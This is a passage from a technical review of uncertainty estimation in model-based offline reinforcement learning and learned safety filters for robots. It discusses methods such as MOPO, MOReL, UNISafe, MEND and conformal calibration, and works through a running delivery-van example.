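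The planner in this experiment never used the irrelevant variables, so noise in them could not have affected it. The seven learned models are a harder test, and neither measure ranked them reliably. One network was trained on 12,000 random steps, which rarely included the agent picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict the pickup, and the agent never reached the goal. Another network, trained only on the relevant variables, had the lowest relevant error of all, but the agent succeeded in only 4% of episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to predictions that drifted away from the training distribution. They also tried and failed to estimate from data which variables matter.

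A world model's latent variables have no obvious meaning, so Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, divided the error differently. They executed 300 candidate action sequences from the same starting state in a simulator and compared the outcomes with the model's predictions. The error has two parts: a centre error, which is the same for all candidates, and a response error, which differs between them. The average squared error is exactly the sum of the average squares of the two parts.

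They tested four world models on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task. The centre error was the larger part of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14, correcting only the response error improved the ranking of candidates and the quality of the best 30 more than correcting only the centre error did, even though it left more total error. The opposite did not hold with statistical confidence in any combination. The result isn't general, because correcting the centre error worked better on two tasks in a separate experiment with LeWM, which executed the average of the selected plans.

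On Cube, Min and colleagues encoded the real final images and ranked the candidates by their latent distance to the goal. This ranking had almost no correlation with the physical result. Even a perfect dynamics model would not have solved this problem, because the latent distance was itself a poor measure of success.

Applying these findings to training hasn't yet produced better planners. In 72 training runs, Min and colleagues tried several objectives meant to improve the model's predictions of how the effects of actions differ. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target, one objective reduced the response error by 8.4% compared with ordinary training. The success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

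## Can a model's own uncertainty replace a density estimate?

A density guard rules out whatever is rare in the data, although a planner only needs to avoid places where its dynamics model is wrong. A model can be wrong about common inputs, as with the faulty labels on Wall, and right about rare ones. Estimating the model's error directly would let the planner use good predictions in unfamiliar places. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. It trains a policy on recordings of a simulated robot learning to run forward, but with a new reward for jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 on the new reward, and MOPO's policy scored 4,017. Methods that keep the policy close to recorded behaviour scored at most 1,070.

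### Ensembles of probabilistic networks

The usual error estimate comes from an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which they process the data. For a single state variable and N networks, the variance of the combined prediction is

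σ\*² = (1/N) Σ σ_i² + (1/N) Σ (μ_i − μ\*)²,

where μ\* is the average of the means. The first term is the randomness that the networks attribute to the system itself. The second is their disagreement, which stands for epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict a van's speed one second from now. On a valley road they predict 9.9, 10, 10, 10 and 10.1 m/s, and on a gravel track 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 m/s. Both sets of predictions average 10 m/s, but their standard deviation is 0.06 m/s on the road and 2 m/s on the gravel. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but their different starting weights can lead to different answers where data are scarce.

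Disagreement between networks can't reveal an error they all share. If the error of network i is b + e_i, where b is the shared part, the spread of their predictions depends only on the e_i. Five networks trained on dry roads may all predict dry grip on the icy pass, and adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't help.

### MOPO: subtracting a penalty from the reward

MOPO trains a policy inside the learned model but replaces the reward r(s,a) with r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the penalty's strength. This is a form of pessimism, which means scoring a plan by a low estimate of its value where the model is uncertain.

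The argument for the penalty starts from an exact equation, like the one in Jamieson's lecture, that sums the effects of the model's errors over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. As in the simulation lemma, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share u(s,a) of the probability, each visit adds at most γu(s,a)/(1−γ) to the gap between predicted and true return. With λ = γ/(1−γ), the penalised return therefore never exceeds the true return.

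Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π, J̃(π) its penalised return in the model, and U(π) the discounted sum of u along its path in the model. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised return, then for any other policy π

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The first step holds because J̃ is a lower bound, and the second because π̂ maximises it. In the third, one λU(π) is the penalty and the other allows for the model undervaluing π. The policy that collected the data should have a small U, so π̂ should do at least about as well as that policy.

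With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so the theoretical penalty for an error of 1% is 0.99 per step, almost the largest possible reward. The theory also requires u to be at least as large as the true error at every state and action. Yu and colleagues assume such a u in the proof, but in practice they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts and tune λ by hand. This quantity does not measure disagreement among the networks, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks theoretical guarantees.

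The penalty still improved results. Yu and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, using four datasets for each from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the other, a mixture of expert and mediocre recordings of the hopping robot, it lowered the score from 56 to 24, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

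### MOReL: stopping at unfamiliar pairs

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It counts a state-action pair as known if the model is guaranteed to misplace at most a share α of the probability there. All other pairs lead to an artificial halt state, which the system never leaves and which earns the lowest possible reward, −R, at every step. No real outcome of an unknown pair can be worse than this, so the halt state can't make a policy look better than it is.

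If the distribution of starting states is known, a policy's return in this modified model exceeds its true return by at most 2γRα/(1−γ)². The modified model may undervalue the policy by up to the same amount plus (2R/(1−γ))·E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. The sum of these two bounds limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the α terms contribute at most 40 to the shortfall, out of a possible 200. The E[γ^T] term contributes at most 73 if the best policy reaches an unknown pair after 100 steps, and at most 1.3 if it does so after 500.

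Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy pass briefly through uncertain states and return to familiar ones. A halt state forbids this, but it also prevents a large predicted reward from outweighing the uncertainty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the idea. It ends imagined trajectories at unreliable state-action pairs and shows that this is equivalent to a halt state with zero reward. Such a halt isn't always pessimistic, because if rewards can be negative, stopping may be better than continuing.

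Kidambi and colleagues call a state-action pair "known" only if the model's accuracy there can be guaranteed, so a pair where the model happens to be accurate may still count as unknown. Their practical detector, which provides no such guarantee, trains four networks and calls a pair known if the largest difference between any two predictions is below a tuned threshold. The method using this detector gave the best results on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. In the training runs that Kidambi and colleagues plotted, the return in the modified model never substantially exceeded the real return, so the detector apparently caught the important errors on those tasks.

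### What the theory of pessimism requires

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives a condition under which a penalty is sufficient. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every state and action from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a), and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is valid if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the estimation error at every state and action simultaneously. With a valid penalty, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

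This result doesn't require the data to cover bad options, because a valid penalty stops them from looking good by chance. Suppose the data contain 10,000 trials of an action whose true average reward is 0.5 and one trial of another whose true average is 0, and each reward has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The action with one trial has about a 31% chance of looking better, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Subtracting 3/√n from each action's observed average, where n is its number of trials, lowers this chance to about 0.03%.

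Jin and colleagues prove that a penalty computed from the data is valid when the transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear functions of a known list of features φ(s,a). The penalty is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs, and β depends on the number of features, the horizon and the required confidence.

Replacing density with uncertainty changes very little if every state-action pair has its own feature. The penalty for a pair with n records is then β/√(n+1), so it grows as 1/√P when the density P falls, like the error of a count-based density estimate. For discrete problems, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a sharper bound, which also divides by the square root of the data density.

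With shared features, the uncertainty penalty can stay finite where the data density is zero. Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 0.1 in the data. At a feature value of 1, the density is zero, but the penalty is only ten times as large as at 0.1, so the planner may use the model there if the reward is high enough. This is safe only if the system is still linear at 1, which data from 0 to 0.1 can't confirm.

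With neural networks, the engineer isn't given features in which the system is linear. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the remaining problem as finding a valid penalty that is also small enough to be useful. A constant penalty equal to the largest possible error is always valid, but useless. A learned penalty may be small, but it has to be correct on inputs missing from the data, and a learned density has the same problem.

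The van example shows why a stronger penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose the ensemble predicts 18 minutes by the icy pass, with a disagreement of 0.5 minutes, and 30 minutes by the valley road, with a disagreement of 0.1. If the planner adds k times the disagreement to each predicted time, it avoids the pass only when k is above 30. But a k that large would also make it reject a safe new shortcut with a true time of 20 minutes and the same disagreement of 0.5. The logs contain no trips over the pass or the shortcut, so they can't be used to choose k.

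The proof only requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error along the learned policy's path, and small along the best policy's path. But the learned policy depends on the penalty, and a search for high scores tends to find places where the penalty is too small. The simplest way to rule this out is to require the penalty to be at least as large as the error everywhere.

### Does disagreement track the error?

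Even an invalid penalty is useful if it is usually large where the error is large. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using two simulated robots, the hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. They trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on datasets from other policies. They then trained policies inside the models without a penalty, selected the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their imagined steps in the real simulator.

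The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and the true prediction error. A correlation of 1 means that the two rank all inputs in the same order.

| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
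| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of combined prediction | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These correlations are high for such simple measures. When a policy has exploited the model, they fall on HalfCheetah but not on the hopper. We would expect the fall on HalfCheetah if optimisation selects the errors that the measures miss. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties need to be better at detecting the errors that arise in training.

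They also tested whether each measure could pick out the 10% of imagined steps with the largest prediction errors. The standard deviation of the combined prediction ranked a random step from this group above a random other step with probability 0.90. For finding the steps furthest from any recorded pair, the probability was 0.79. The measure therefore tracked the model's error more closely than it tracked distance from the data, and it sometimes gave low uncertainty to distant points. A density guard would have rejected some of those points although the model predicted them well. This is the best evidence for replacing density with uncertainty, at least when the state is a short list of positions and speeds.

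The uncertainty measures still need tuning. Lu and colleagues searched over the type and strength of the penalty, the number of networks and the length of the imagined trajectories, separately for each of 12 datasets. Tuning raised MOPO's average score from 34 to 65. The best penalty strength ranged from 0.2 to 39, and the best number of networks from 6 to 13. An engineer with only a fixed dataset can't test each setting on the real system. When a single automatic rule set the penalty strength for all datasets, the average was 49.

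### Some failures persist with a perfect model

The success of these penalties is good evidence that they detect model error only if they work by correcting it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, which reduced the model error and every penalty based on it to zero. If model error were the problem, performance should have improved, but it collapsed on two of three robots.

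The table shows average scores over three datasets per robot. MOBILE is a more recent penalty method, and RAVL is Sims and colleagues' alternative.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

The cause is how these methods learn long-run values. To limit accumulated errors, they generate only short trajectories of k steps, each starting from a recorded state. They update the estimated value of each state using the estimated value of the next one. Some states, called edge-of-reach states, can be reached only at the last step of such a trajectory. No trajectory continues from them, so training uses their values but never corrects them. The policy learns to reach whichever of these states have overestimated values,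 and the overestimates then spread to the states before them.

Two observations support this explanation. The estimated values grew so large that they would have required rewards of about 10⁸, but rewards in the imagined data stayed below 10. The same collapse also occurred in a simple two-dimensional task with exact dynamics, where inserting the correct values at 0.4% of the states prevented it.

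RAVL drops the penalty on the dynamics model and instead trains several value networks, using the lowest of their estimates for the next state. This is still a pessimistic method based on disagreement, but the disagreement is about values instead of dynamics. Sims and colleagues found that the two kinds of disagreement are correlated. They argue that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data.

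This weakens the benchmark evidence for MOPO, but not Lu and colleagues' correlations, which compare uncertainty directly with true prediction error. The result may also not apply fully to MOReL's original implementation, which improves its policy with a different algorithm. A planner that only adds up predicted rewards over H steps has no value network, so it can't have this problem. Sims and colleagues also note that dynamics models are highly accurate on these benchmarks, and that both problems could occur together in other settings.

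### Imagined trajectories that return to familiar states

World models raise a different difficulty because the model itself produces the state whose uncertainty is measured. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the recurrent state-space model, the world model in the widely used Dreamer method. Dreamer learns a latent state from camera images and trains its policy on imagined latent trajectories.

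Berger and colleagues used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah run, a hopper hop and a walker run. They trained each of two versions of the model five times per task, using different random seeds and a million environment steps per run. For each trained model, five additional networks learned to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the measure of uncertainty. From a large set of 50-step trajectories, they selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They generated ten new 50-step trajectories from each state, which gives 500 per task for each kind of start.

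To measure the physical error, they trained a decoder to convert latent states into body positions, executed the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the decoded positions with the simulated ones. The error grew along the imagined trajectories, whether they began in familiar or unfamiliar states. The disagreement stayed low throughout the trajectories that began in familiar states. In the others it was high at first but quickly fell to the same level, even as the physical error kept growing.

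A two-dimensional projection of the latent states suggests why. Trajectories from unfamiliar states drifted towards regions that were common in training. In an ensemble that predicts body positions and speeds directly, unfamiliar starting states instead led to erratic predictions and high uncertainty. Berger and colleagues call this part of the analysis qualitative and present it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

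Suppose a van starts to slide on ice, and the world model's next few predictions place it back in its lane at normal speed. The next step from that imagined state is easy to predict, so the networks agree, even though the real van is in a ditch. Their disagreement measures only the uncertainty of the next step from the imagined state. A density check would also accept that state, because it looks like ordinary driving. Summing the disagreement along the trajectory would preserve the early warning when the trajectory starts in an unfamiliar state, but it wouldn't help when the starting state is familiar, because the networks give no early warning in that case.

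Berger and colleagues compared predicted and real rewards on 5,000 imagined trajectories per task and found that the model also systematically overestimated rewards. Its one-step reward predictions were accurate when it received a new camera image at every step. The familiar regions probably also had high rewards, because the policy had practised successful behaviour. A planner would then prefer plans that the model wrongly predicts will return to those regions.

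Disagreement may have fallen partly because of how the starting states were chosen, since states picked for having the highest disagreement will usually be followed by less extreme ones, whatever the model does. But selection can't explain why, after familiar starts, the physical error grew while the disagreement stayed low. A poor decoder is also an unlikely cause, because the decoded positions stayed accurate from familiar starts when the model received images.

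Disagreement was still informative about single steps. The unfamiliar starts had both higher disagreement and higher physical error at the beginning. Replanning from a new image after a few steps uses disagreement where it is still informative and gives the trajectory less time to drift. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how this type of world model learns its latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve it. They didn't test other types, such as DINO-WM. Some safety filters for world models rely on the same kind of disagreement.

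### Offline methods without a penalty

Pessimism can also keep a policy from finding better actions when the recorded behaviour is poor. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The data contain only the first, which pays out half the time. Predictions from an ensemble trained on these data differ about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first, so a pessimistic policy with a large enough penalty never tries the second. Ni and colleagues instead treat each network in the ensemble as a possible version of the world, and train a policy with memory to do well on average across all of them. This policy briefly tries the second machine and keeps using it if it pays better. If the second machine is worse, the policy loses a little by trying it.

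Their full method, NEUBAY, applies this idea to robots. It simulates trajectories of 64 to 512 steps, where earlier methods often used five or fewer. Without a penalty, it needs long trajectories to avoid overestimating value. After H simulated steps, the estimated value of the last state has a weight of γ^H. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 95% after 5 steps and 0.6% after 512, so overestimating that value matters much less. This fits Sims and colleagues' explanation of the collapse.

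On 33 datasets from the D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new best results on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of behaviour. Explicit pessimism is therefore not essential on these benchmarks.

NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement to decide where to end an imagined trajectory. When disagreement exceeds a threshold, it stops the trajectory and uses the estimated value of the last state in place of the remaining rewards, without adding a penalty. NEUBAY also needs at least one network in the ensemble to be roughly right about the unfamiliar option. If all the networks predict dry grip on the pass, averaging over them gives the same wrong answer as using one. Trying the icy pass is also riskier than placing one bet on an unknown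 slot machine, because the van may not get a second attempt.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) avoids the uncertainty penalty in another way. Its model predicts the result of several actions at once, and the paper notes that penalising uncertainty about such complex predictions can be difficult. The method therefore trains a second network to imitate the recorded behaviour, samples several action sequences from that network and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This limits the search to actions that the imitation network is likely to produce, and that network learns from the same recordings as the model.

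## Can a learned safety filter detect that its world model is wrong?

A safety filter for a robot with cameras often evaluates an action using the result a world model predicts. If the prediction is wrong, the filter can let a dangerous action through. The filter can catch some of these errors before the robot moves by checking whether the state and action are unfamiliar. If the inputs look familiar but the dynamics have changed, it can detect the error only after the robot has moved, by comparing the result with the prediction.

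### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns from these labels. Its output ℓ(z) for a latent state z is negative if the failure has already happened and positive otherwise.

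The classifier recognises a spill only when it is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore also needs a value function V(z), the lowest ℓ that the robot will encounter from z onwards if it acts as safely as possible. It satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the world model's prediction of the state after action a. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. The other states form a control-invariant set, provided the model is right. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate solution with a discount factor, entirely inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything during this training.

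During operation, the world model predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, it falls back to the action with the highest predicted V.

In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen red block from 36% to 20%. When a real robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15, and three of those four runs each spilled one Skittle.

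The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the two kinds of bag as similar, but the learned dynamics didn't carry over to the new material. They say the filter's assurance holds only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

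Missing data can make such a filter too cautious rather than overconfident. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision, because the model lacked that escape. The opposite error, classifying a state as safe because of an escape that exists only in the model, is more dangerous.

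### The effect of one false escape

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example of such an escape. A simulated car has to avoid two hazards, but the training data never show it entering one of them. When the world model predicts what happens as the car drives into that hazard, the car jumps to a safe position in the next imagined image, which the paper calls a hallucination.

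The value equation spreads such an error to earlier states. Suppose a van is sliding towards a ditch, ℓ is 1 on the road and −1 in the ditch, and every action really ends in the ditch. The correct value of the sliding state is min{1, −1} = −1. If the model wrongly predicts that hard braking returns the van to its lane, where V = 1, the value becomes min{1, 1} = 1. Any earlier state from which the van can enter the slide then also appears safe. The fallback policy learns to brake hard, because that action has the highest predicted value.

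A single wrong prediction can make an unsafe state look safe because the equation takes the maximum over actions. If each of 20 actions independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly predicted to avoid failure, the chance of at least one such error would be about 18%. The Lyapunov density model has the same weakness.

### Counting unfamiliar transitions as failures

UNISafe, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, is designed to block these false escapes. It trains five to ten extra networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. It computes their disagreement u as the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Randomness that all the networks predict alike cancels out, so u should mainly reflect a lack of data.

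UNISafe adds u to the state and replaces the classifier's output with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. A transition with u above ε therefore counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. If the networks disagree about hard braking during a slide, the predicted return to the lane no longer raises the value of the sliding state. The value function also learns to avoid states from which every action is unfamiliar, which a check of the next step alone would miss.

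If even the fallback action exceeds the threshold, the robot stops and waits for a person. This is a reasonable last resort for a robot arm at a table, but a van on ice or a drone in flight may have no safe way to stop.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out data. Suppose an engineer has scores for 99 held-out cases and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This holds even if the score is a poor one, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely.

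Transitions within a trajectory depend on each other, so UNISafe calibrates on whole trajectories. For a real robot playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower, the researchers held out 30 trajectories. They computed the 90th percentile of disagreement across each trajectory's transitions and set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its transitions have disagreement no greater than ε.

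Calibrating the filter on held-out data sets how often it accepts familiar transitions. Those data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so they can't be used to estimate how often the filter misses one. A detector that scored transitions at random could pass the same calibration, but if it accepted 95% of familiar transitions, it would also accept 95% of unfamiliar ones.

An experiment with a simulated car shows how much detectors can differ after the same calibration. The training data were 1,000 drives that never entered the hazard, so each filter had to infer the hazard from the absence of data. The researchers compared each filter's value function with an exact solution and then measured how often the car stayed safe from random starting states.

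| Score for unfamiliarity | Safe states rated safe | Unsafe states rated unsafe | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (UNISafe) | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Density of latent state and action | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| Density of latent state alone | 99% | 56% | 64% |

The calibrated threshold worked well for disagreement, but raising ε by just 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states rated unsafe from 95% to 43%. Conformal prediction couldn't have revealed this drop, because a higher threshold accepts even more of the familiar transitions.

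### Experiments with UNISafe

Disagreement helps less when the training data include some failures. In a second car experiment, the data consisted of 1,000 expert drives and a varying number of random ones. With 50 random drives, the plain latent filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 random drives, both filters had an average accuracy of 97% across safe and unsafe states.

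In a harder simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe with density of latent state and action | 66% | 24% | 10% |
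| UNISafe with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter. A variant that used the variance of the networks' predictions failed in slightly fewer runs, 18%, but left 28% unfinished.

In the Jenga experiment, the robot replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. This is the strongest result for UNISafe, although replays of failures can't show how often the filter would obstruct a competent player.

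The paper acknowledges that the extra networks are separate from the world model and may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

### Should a detector score the transition or the predicted state?

A density check on latent states alone missed many hazards because, after a false escape, the car is in an ordinary position. Berger and colleagues observed a similar drift towards familiar states in Dreamer's imagined trajectories. The UNISafe paper therefore argues that a detector must score the transition, meaning the latent state together with the action.

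*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) instead scores the predicted state, taking into account the current state but not the action. It trains a network on real transitions with noise added to the next state, so the network learns which way and how far to move a noisy state to make it a plausible successor of the current one. If the network's correction to a prediction is large, MEND flags the prediction as a hallucination.

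MEND was tested on the world model DINO-WM in two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. A prediction counted as wrong if its error was above the median. MEND rated a random wrong prediction as more suspicious than a random right one with probability 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian density. Giving the network the action as well left the Wall figure at 0.80.

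This is consistent with the case for scoring transitions, because MEND also compares two successive states. A density model for single states could not flag a van's jump from a ditch to its lane, because the lane is a familiar place. MEND could flag the jump as unfamiliar without knowing the action.

A world model can predict a state that is reachable but would follow from a different action, and a filter needs to consider the action to detect this error. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to do so with a network that infers the action from the two states, but it did no better than chance, with a score of 0.49. They explain that the world model receives the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions tend to be consistent with that action. They expect the action to be more useful in environments with randomness.

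MEND also can detect a wrong prediction only if the prediction is implausible. If the world model predicts ordinary braking on an icy road, the predicted position and speed follow plausibly from the current ones. A detector that also takes the action as input has the same problem if all its networks were trained on data from dry roads. The evidence for MEND is also more limited than the evidence for UNISafe, because Alrasheed and colleagues haven't tested MEND in a controller.

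### Using observations to adjust the filter

Once the robot has acted, a new image provides evidence that wasn't in the training data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this evidence in a method called ACoFi. Before each action, a learned function Q predicts how safe the action is. After the next image arrives, the encoder infers a state from it, and the filter uses that state's value to compute an updated estimate R. The score max{Q − R, 0} measures how much the first estimate exceeded the second. If recent scores are high, ACoFi requires a larger safety margin before it accepts the next action.

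In CarGoal, a simulated driving task with obstacles, ACoFi had 36 steps per 1,000 with a negative learned safety value, compared with 140 for a filter with a fixed threshold. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter and 5.9 without one. However, these results use the learned value function, not collisions, to count unsafe steps, so they omit dangerous states that the function wrongly rates as safe.

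The same weakness affects ACoFi's score, because Q and R both depend on what the value function learned inside the world model. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times faster inside a slippery zone, which was absent from the 1,500 training drives. In the run they illustrate, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit the obstacle. A faster car needs more room to turn, but the value function rated each new position as if the car were still moving at its usual speed, so the two estimates agreed.

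UNISafe's disagreement also stayed below its threshold until the collision. A map of the disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. This matches Khan and Šiljak's result with a slippery floor in Push-T.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. This distance rose sharply when the car entered the zone. Their filter uses recent distances to set a radius around the next predicted state. It then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value and overrides the action if that value is too low. In the illustrated run, the filter intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

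They also tested a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. To create a mismatch, they changed the length of the world model's time step or delayed its images by up to four steps. Their filter had the highest success rate and failed much less often than ACoFi or the plain latent filter. UNISafe failed least often, but it left many runs unfinished because it repeatedly classified the state as unfamiliar and switched to the fallback policy, which stalled the arm.

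The hardware experiment used a robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented a substantial number of failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the plain filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the images arrived ten steps (about two thirds of a second) late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

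Disagreement could detect the jerk because the action was unusual. Cao and Bansal suggest that disagreement responded too weakly to the delay because the latent states stayed within the range that the world model had learned. The delay test also suits their method well, since delayed images create the gap between prediction and observation that the method measures. The slippery zone is a more natural test of changed dynamics, but for that test they describe single runs and give no failure rates.

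The signal also depends on learned components. The encoder takes the world model's prediction as an input along with the image, so it may hide part of the gap. A large gap can also be harmless. In one hardware run, the gap spiked when the tomato bounced around in the pan, which is hard to predict but didn't cause a failure.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The filter starts each run with its largest radius, which offers some protection before it has observed any errors. After that, it becomes more cautious only after observing an error. For a van on the icy pass, the first large error may come after the wheels have lost their grip.

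### What conformal guarantees need

A conformal threshold is valid for new cases that are exchangeable with the calibration cases, but a filter can break exchangeability by changing what the robot does. Suppose the delivery firm calibrates an error threshold that its model exceeds on 10% of recorded trips. All of those trips are on a gravel track that 20% of trips use, so the model exceeds the threshold on half of the gravel trips. If a new filter keeps overriding vans on the main road and the planner responds by sending 80% of trips over the gravel, the model will exceed the threshold on 40% of trips, even though neither the model nor the roads have changed.

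*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar circular dependence for a car among pedestrians. The car's plan depends on how far pedestrians may stray from their predicted paths, and that distance depends on how the car drives. Calibration data collected with a slow car doesn't cover what pedestrians do when the car accelerates. *When Environments Shift* (2026) likewise rules out simply reusing calibration data after traffic or visibility changes.

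Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin each time the plan changes. If a pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.5 metres for each unit of change in the plan, a change of 0.2 adds 0.1 metres to the margin. The guarantee still holds after the update, but it requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react and a starting margin that is already safe, and an engineer with only a learned world model rarely has either.

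Weighted conformal prediction corrects for the shift by weighting each calibration case by the ratio of its probability under the new behaviour to its probability under the old. In the van example, gravel trips get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives the correct error rate of 40%. If the firm wrongly estimates the weight as 2, it expects an error rate of only 20%. The weight is the same density ratio q/P that determines a planner's average error, so it is hardest to estimate where data are scarce.

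In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out an exception. If the environment stays the same and only the agent's choice of actions changes, the agent can compute the ratio exactly from the old and new action probabilities. Over many steps, however, the ratios multiply, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. The exception also doesn't cover a road that has become icy, because the dynamics have changed too.

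Prinster and colleagues note that choosing the most ambitious policy whose calibrated risk still looks safe favours policies whose estimated risk is lower than their true risk. This is the optimizer's curse again, and an ordinary conformal guarantee doesn't account for it.

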